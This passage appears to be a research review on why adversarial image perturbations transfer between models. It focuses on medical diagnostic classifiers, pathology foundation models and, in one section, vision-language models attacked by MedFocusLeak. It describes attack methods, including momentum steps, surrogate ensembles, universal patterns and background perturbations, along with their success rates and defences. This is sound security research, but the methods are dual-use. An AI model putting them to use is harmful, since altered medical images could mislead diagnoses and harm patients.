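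*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial fragility comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Features then have to share neurons, and changing one interferes with others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that correlations in the data determine which features share neurons. Models with similar representations should therefore have similar weaknesses. The evidence that superposition causes fragility comes mostly from toy models, since researchers have no good way to control superposition in a full-sized network.

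However, a perturbation can transfer between models whose internal representations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways. For example, one might rotate its internal features and undo the rotation in the next layer. A perturbation of the pixels must change both networks' outputs equally, but a perturbation of one network's internal features usually fails on the other unless their representations are aligned. The paper reports the same contrast in image classifiers.

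### What the accounts predict for diagnostic models

The three main accounts imply different things about the conditions that Bortsova and colleagues varied.

| Account | Shared pre-training | Different architecture | Different training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Helps if fine-tuning keeps the shared features | Hurts if the new architecture learns other features | Little effect if the images come from the same source |
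| Aligned boundaries | Helps only if it brings the boundaries closer | Little effect if the boundaries still coincide | Little effect if the task fixes the boundaries |
| Surrogate variance | Helps by making separate training runs more alike | A simpler surrogate may beat a matching one | Hurts, especially with a complex surrogate |

The retinal results fit the first and third accounts, since sharing ImageNet weights mattered more than sharing an architecture. On all three tasks, transfer between networks of the same architecture weakened when they were trained on different patients. This favours the variance account, because both halves of each dataset came from the same collection, so the networks should have learned the same non-robust features.

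In the lymph node results, perturbations transferred less well between pre-trained networks of the same architecture than between randomly initialised ones. None of the explanations predicts this difference, which could be partly chance.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Zhang and colleagues found that as they increased the perturbation budget used to adversarially train a surrogate, its transfer success first rose and then fell. The initial rise is expected if smooth surrogates transfer better, because adversarial training flattens the loss around each training image.

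They explain the pattern as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and its similarity to ordinary models. Near a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature, so training on such perturbations penalises curvature. In their measurements, curvature fell steeply as the training budget ε rose from zero and then levelled off, while the similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of ordinary models kept declining. Adversarial training with a small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, while larger budgets mostly reduce similarity.

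The table shows how often PGD perturbations made for an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled three other networks. The images came from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack budget | Surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Ordinary | 11.2% | 17.5% | 7.6% |
| 4/255 | Adversarially trained | 14.7% | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| 8/255 | Ordinary | 28.7% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
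| 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 52.1% | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 16/255 | Ordinary | 61.7% | 81.4% | 49.3% |
| 16/255 | Adversarially trained | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The advantage was small at 4/255 and very large at 16/255. It was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained surrogate at 4/255 did better against VGG-16 (50.3% compared with 42.3%) but worse against DenseNet-121 (65.3% compared with 70.7%).

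These results qualify Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose a simple, strongly regularised surrogate. Heavy adversarial training produces very smooth models that transfer poorly, so smoothness is not enough. Accuracy on unperturbed images is also an unreliable guide to transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained some surrogates on altered images, such as photographs with a patch of another pasted in, and the methods that produced the most accurate surrogates led to the worst transfer. With heavy use of patches, attack success against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 fell from 79.9% to 19.5% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy adversarial training and altered images both move the training data away from ordinary photographs, so the surrogate's gradients no longer resemble those of a normally trained model.

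*Defense That Attacks* (2025) extends the comparison to 36 adversarially trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, and finds that they are consistently better surrogates than ordinary models. In one of its main comparisons, however, every attacked model was also adversarially trained. Adversarially trained surrogates and targets may share robust features that ordinary surrogates lack, so the result does not show that a strongly robust surrogate is the best choice against an ordinary diagnostic classifier.

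## What makes perturbations carry over better

Researchers have proposed many methods to make perturbations transfer, and each one targets a suspected cause of failure. If a method works, that is evidence for the cause it targets, unless the method also helps in some other way, such as by making the perturbation larger.

### Momentum and Nesterov steps

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that repeated FGSM steps overfit the surrogate because each step greedily follows the newest gradient, which can lead into a poor local maximum. Their attack keeps a running total m of past gradients and steps along its sign:

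mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + ∇L(x + δₜ, y) / ‖∇L(x + δₜ, y)‖₁

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) )

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the attack is ordinary repeated FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −2, 3 and −2 in arbitrary units. Without momentum, the pixel moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the pixel moves up every time.

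On ImageNet photographs, perturbations made on one network with repeated FGSM steps fooled three other ordinary networks 19.6% of the time on average. A single FGSM step fooled them 26.6% of the time. Adding momentum to the repeated steps raised their rate to 44.1%, while white-box success stayed at 100%.

A Nesterov step uses the same running total but computes the gradient slightly ahead, where the total is about to take the image. If the attack is about to overshoot, the gradient there already points back. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks under the same settings, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table shows their success rates averaged over the attacked models.

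| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Repeated FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| With momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| With Nesterov steps | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% |

These rates include images that the attacked models already got wrong. Those errors can't explain the differences between rows, because every row uses the same attacked models. However, one adversarially trained network in the benchmark misclassified between 39.7% and 41.9% of the images under each of the five attacks, so it probably got most of those wrong without an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by testing only images that every surrogate and attacked model classifies correctly before the attack. It also adds stricter tests, because large distortions can inflate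 transfer rates.

Momentum steadies the search, but it also tends to produce a larger perturbation within the same budget. In the example, the pixel without momentum ends unchanged, while the pixel with momentum moves four steps towards the limit. *The strength of Nesterov's accelerated gradient in boosting transferability* (Lin and Long, 2025) compares PGD with Nesterov steps, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4/255. The average success rate on eleven other networks was 41.3% for PGD and 55.4% for Nesterov steps, but the Nesterov images differed more from the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.05 compared with 0.02 for PGD.

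Perturbation size is probably only part of the explanation. Lin and Long's attack replaces the sign with a step size that adapts to each pixel, and uses an image-generating diffusion model to keep the result looking natural. It reached 59.9% with an LPIPS distance of only 0.03. The diffusion model may have contributed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the steadier direction.

The medical evidence is mixed. In multi-class tests by Li and colleagues for their LatAtk paper, momentum raised the average transfer rate on skin images from 23.5% for PGD to 35.4%, but lowered it on retinal photographs from 80.2% to 73.2%. All their networks started from ImageNet weights, so momentum may have had little overfitting to correct on retinal images. Curl and colleagues tested momentum, Nesterov steps and variance tuning, and every attack with a single surrogate transferred at a rate between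 80.5% and 81.4%. They had not trained their models for the medical tasks, so this result can't be used to rank the attacks.

### Averaging over nearby and altered images

Variance tuning reduces the influence of local peculiarities in the surrogate's loss. At each step, it samples random points around the current image, averages their gradients, and corrects the image's own gradient by the difference. The attack then roughly follows the neighbourhood's average slope, which a slope at only one point barely affects.

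In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to repeated FGSM raised success by 20 points on convolutional networks and 10 points on transformers. Adding variance tuning to momentum raised it by a further 15 and 24 points, respectively. Local peculiarities therefore seem to matter most when the surrogate and the attacked model have very different designs. Variance tuning needs many more gradients per step (Curl and colleagues used 20 samples), but the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because extra PGD steps often fail to improve transfer.

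Input transformations apply the same idea to altered copies of the image. The attack might randomly resize and pad the image before computing each gradient, average gradients over darker copies, or average them over slightly shifted copies. Lin and Long tested all three with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Resizing and darker copies each gave an average success rate of 51.6%, and the two together gave 57.7%. Shifts alone gave 44.7%, slightly more than PGD, but adding them to the other two lowered the rate to 50.7%.

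Lin and Long suggest that averaging over shifts removes fine detail that the attack needs to fool other models. Averaging evidently helps only if it removes more of what is specific to the surrogate than of what the models share.

### Several surrogates at once

A perturbation that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Dong, Liao and colleagues combine K surrogates by averaging their logits:

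z(x) = Σₖ wₖ zₖ(x), with weights wₖ that are at least 0 and add up to 1

The attack then computes the cross-entropy of z and follows its gradient with momentum, as if the surrogates were a single network. In experiments, this worked better than averaging the networks' probabilities or losses.

A two-class example suggests why averaging the surrogates' losses works less well than averaging their logits. Suppose one surrogate already misclassifies the image, with a margin of −4, and another still classifies it correctly, with a margin of 3. The gradient of each network's cross-entropy is scaled by the probability the network assigns to the wrong class, which is 0.98 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The averaged loss therefore gives about 20 times as much weight to the network that the attack has already fooled. With averaged logits, the combined margin is −0.5 and both networks get the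 same factor, 0.62.

An attacker could instead look for a single better surrogate, but robustness against white-box attacks seems a poor guide. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that slight adversarial training improves a surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) picked ten surrogates from 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the transfer of its perturbations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance.

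### One fixed pattern against pathology foundation models

The attacks described so far use a loss built from class scores, which depend on the surrogate's last layer. A feature-space loss instead pushes the surrogate's internal features away from those of the original image. It suits pathology foundation models, large networks trained on millions of tissue images, mostly without labels. These models turn each image into a list of features, on which developers train a small classifier for each diagnostic task.

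*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* combines a feature-space loss with a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that an attacker adds to every image. To compute the pattern, called UTAP, its developers used PGD to lower the cosine similarity between the features of original and altered images, averaged over 900 small patches of bowel tissue. They computed it on one foundation model, UNI2-h, without using the classifier that turns features into tissue types.

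They then trained a linear classifier on each of seven foundation models and tested it on patches from 50 other patients. The task has nine tissue classes, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

| Foundation model | Unaltered patches | With the pattern from UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Accuracy also fell substantially on the other four models. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect on any of them, so the damage came from the pattern's structure. Image-specific FGSM perturbations were much weaker, leaving accuracy at 67.2% for UNI2-h and 70.5% for Virchow2.

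All seven are vision transformers that cut the image into a grid of squares, and the pattern contains traces of this grid as well as dark spots that resemble cell nuclei. UTAP's developers suggest that it exploits both the grid and the models' shared reliance on nuclei. The same pattern also worked on two convolutional pathology networks, which don't divide images this way, so a shared grid can't be the whole explanation. On a collection of lung and colon images, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.9% for KimiaNet and from 83.1% to 20.0% for CSCO. The nucleus explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to add realistic nuclei without an optimised pattern.

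The study varied several parts of the method, and the results mostly fit the view that attacks fail to transfer because they overfit.

- **Regularisation.** While computing the pattern, the developers hid random parts of it and ignored gradients that passed through the transformer's attention, which relates parts of the image to one another. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models.
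- **Step size.** Larger steps always strengthened the attack on UNI2-h, but a middling step size transferred best.
- **Number of surrogates.** When the developers switched between several foundation models during the search, a larger pool gave broader and more even transfer to models outside it, but did less damage to each model inside.
- **Loss.** Cross-entropy transferred less well than the feature-space loss to every other foundation model.

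The step-size result is also evidence against the objection about perturbation size. Larger steps left more pixels at the edge of the budget, but the largest steps did not transfer best, as they should have if only size mattered. The comparison of losses is less conclusive because cross-entropy gave a weaker attack overall, not just a less transferable one.

The study's main weakness is the size of the pattern. Its budget was 20/255, nearly eight times the 2.55/255 that Bortsova and colleagues found almost imperceptible in tissue images, and smaller budgets did less damage. The UTAP paper calls altered bowel images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but it also reports clear visual changes in images from a second collection, and it describes no blinded comparison by pathologists. These results show that the models share weaknesses, but it is less clear that an attacker could exploit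 them unnoticed.

### New images and new models

Transfer to another image is different from transfer to another model. An ordinary transfer attack computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on images that weren't used to compute it, even if the model stays the same. UTAP transferred in both ways, while other patterns in the study did not. The table gives UNI2-h's accuracy, which was 97.4% without an attack.

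| What each pattern was made for | Images used to make it | New images |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, with cross-entropy | 0% | 95.0% |
| One patch, with a feature-based loss | 0.8% | 89.5% |
| One tissue class | 1.4% | 29.8% |
| All patches (UTAP) | 14.1% | 12.3% |

The class-specific pattern is applied to new images from the same tissue class. A pattern that has to work on many images loses some strength on each one but depends less on their individual details. Using a feature-based loss did not make a single-patch pattern universal, so UTAP's ability to work on new images probably came from the 900 patches used to compute it. Using more patches, up to 100,000, brought no significant improvement.

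All the figures in the table come from UNI2-h, so the single-patch results don't measure transfer to other models. The UTAP paper cites them as evidence of both limited transferability and limited universality, but they support only the conclusion about universality. Computing a pattern on many images may also help it work on new models, since the pattern can't rely on the surrogate's behaviour around any single image. Testing this would require applying the single-patch perturbations to their original patches and running other models on the results.

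### Changing the lesion or the background

Two recent attacks take opposite approaches to choosing which part of a medical image to change. LatAtk, by Li and colleagues, changes only the lesion. It finds the lesion with a segmentation network and trains a second network to perturb it. The loss rewards wrong answers and changes in the regions that the surrogate relies on, and it penalises changes in texture. The table shows success rates averaged over the twelve pairs in which the surrogate and attacked networks differ.

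| Task | PGD | LatAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven classes | 23.5% | 56.9% |
| Skin, two classes | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Retina, five classes | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| Retina, two classes | 76.2% | 87.4% |

Existing errors inflate both columns, and LatAtk's gain is large only for skin images with seven classes.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from targeting the lesion. Li and colleagues report that LatAtk did better with the lesion mask than without it. An ideal attack would never benefit from a mask, because it could leave the rest of the image unchanged without one. The mask may therefore have reduced overfitting, and a mask over healthy skin might have done the same. The retinal results are even weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues say the segmentation network was trained on skin lesions and mention no training on retinal ones.

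*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called MedFocusLeak on vision-language models. The attack changes only the background of an image and leaves the diagnostically important region intact. Using four public image encoders as surrogates, it pulls the features of background patches towards those of an image that carries a false finding. An extra loss term shifts the surrogates' attention from the lesion to the background.

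A language model compared each model's answers before and after the attack and scored the change in diagnosis from 0 to 1. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 on a medical model, BioMedLlama-Vision. The best of five earlier attacks scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.62 on the same models. Without the attention term, the Qwen score fell from 0.74 to 0.55, so that term seems to matter. Two models that reason before answering were harder to mislead. The attack scored 0.46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1.

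These scores don't measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. Some of the measured change may also be ordinary variation, because a vision-language model can give different answers to the same unaltered image, and the paper reports no score for such pairs of answers. The perturbations were visible to some extent. Medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant noticeable changes and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original.

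Both choices of region can work, because the predicted rise in the loss is a sum over pixels. Suppose a lesion covers 10% of an image, and the average gradient per pixel is five times as large inside it as outside. If the same change is allowed everywhere, the lesion contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units to the sum and the background 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Changing either region could be enough to change the classifier's answer. Ma and colleagues had also found that the sensitive areas of some medical images extend well beyond the lesion.

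Neither study shows that its region is better. They attacked different kinds of model with different losses, and neither describes testing the same attack on the other region. A fair comparison would keep the model, loss, budget and number of changed pixels the same. The best region could also depend on the type of image. Ghosh and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker on pathology slides, which have little background. Leaving the lesion alone makes it easier to argue that the medical content is unchanged, but perturbations are easier to see on a smooth background than on textured tissue.

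### Private weights and shared backbones

Keeping a model's weights private prevents a direct white-box attack, but it protects less if the model contains a public backbone, a pre-trained network on which many developers build. The UTAP pattern, for example, was computed without using any of the diagnostic classifiers, so keeping only the classifier secret would not have protected a company from this attack if it had disclosed which backbone it used.

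The UTAP paper also tested a larger system, SlideChat, which answers questions about whole pathology slides. SlideChat passes features from a public encoder called CONCH to a language model. A pattern computed on CONCH alone lowered SlideChat's average accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy in predicting oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. The drop in average accuracy was modest, but the attack needed no access to the language model or to the layer connecting it to CONCH.

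Private weights should give more protection when the developer has changed the backbone. All of the foundation models in these tests were frozen, so training for the diagnostic task left their published weights unchanged. Fine-tuning would change the features and might make a perturbation computed on the public version less effective, though perhaps not by much, since perturbations transferred well between retinal models that had started from the same ImageNet weights. The paper's claim that proprietary and regulated products are vulnerable goes beyond its evidence, because it tested none.

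Sharing a backbone also makes failures correlated. Suppose ten hospitals use products from ten companies, all built on one frozen public encoder. A pattern that disrupts the encoder's features could affect all ten products, even though they have different classifiers and training data. A second product is therefore a poor check on the first if both use the same encoder. The transfer from UNI2-h to Virchow2 suggests that even a product with a different encoder may not be independent enough to serve as a check, at least at a budget of 20/255.

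Repairing a shared backbone could in principle protect every product built on it, but the repairs tested so far are discouraging. Blurring the images removed most of UTAP's effect, but it also removed detail that pathologists need, and a new pattern computed with the blur in place got around it. Robustness tokens, which are extra learned inputs meant to stabilise a transformer's features, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

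A small detector did better, catching 99.7% of altered patches and wrongly flagging 1.3% of normal ones. The paper describes no attack designed to evade it, a gap shared with the earlier detectors of adversarial medical images. Comparing each file with a cryptographic fingerprint taken at capture would reveal later changes without having to recognise the pattern, but it would miss a perturbation already on the glass slide.
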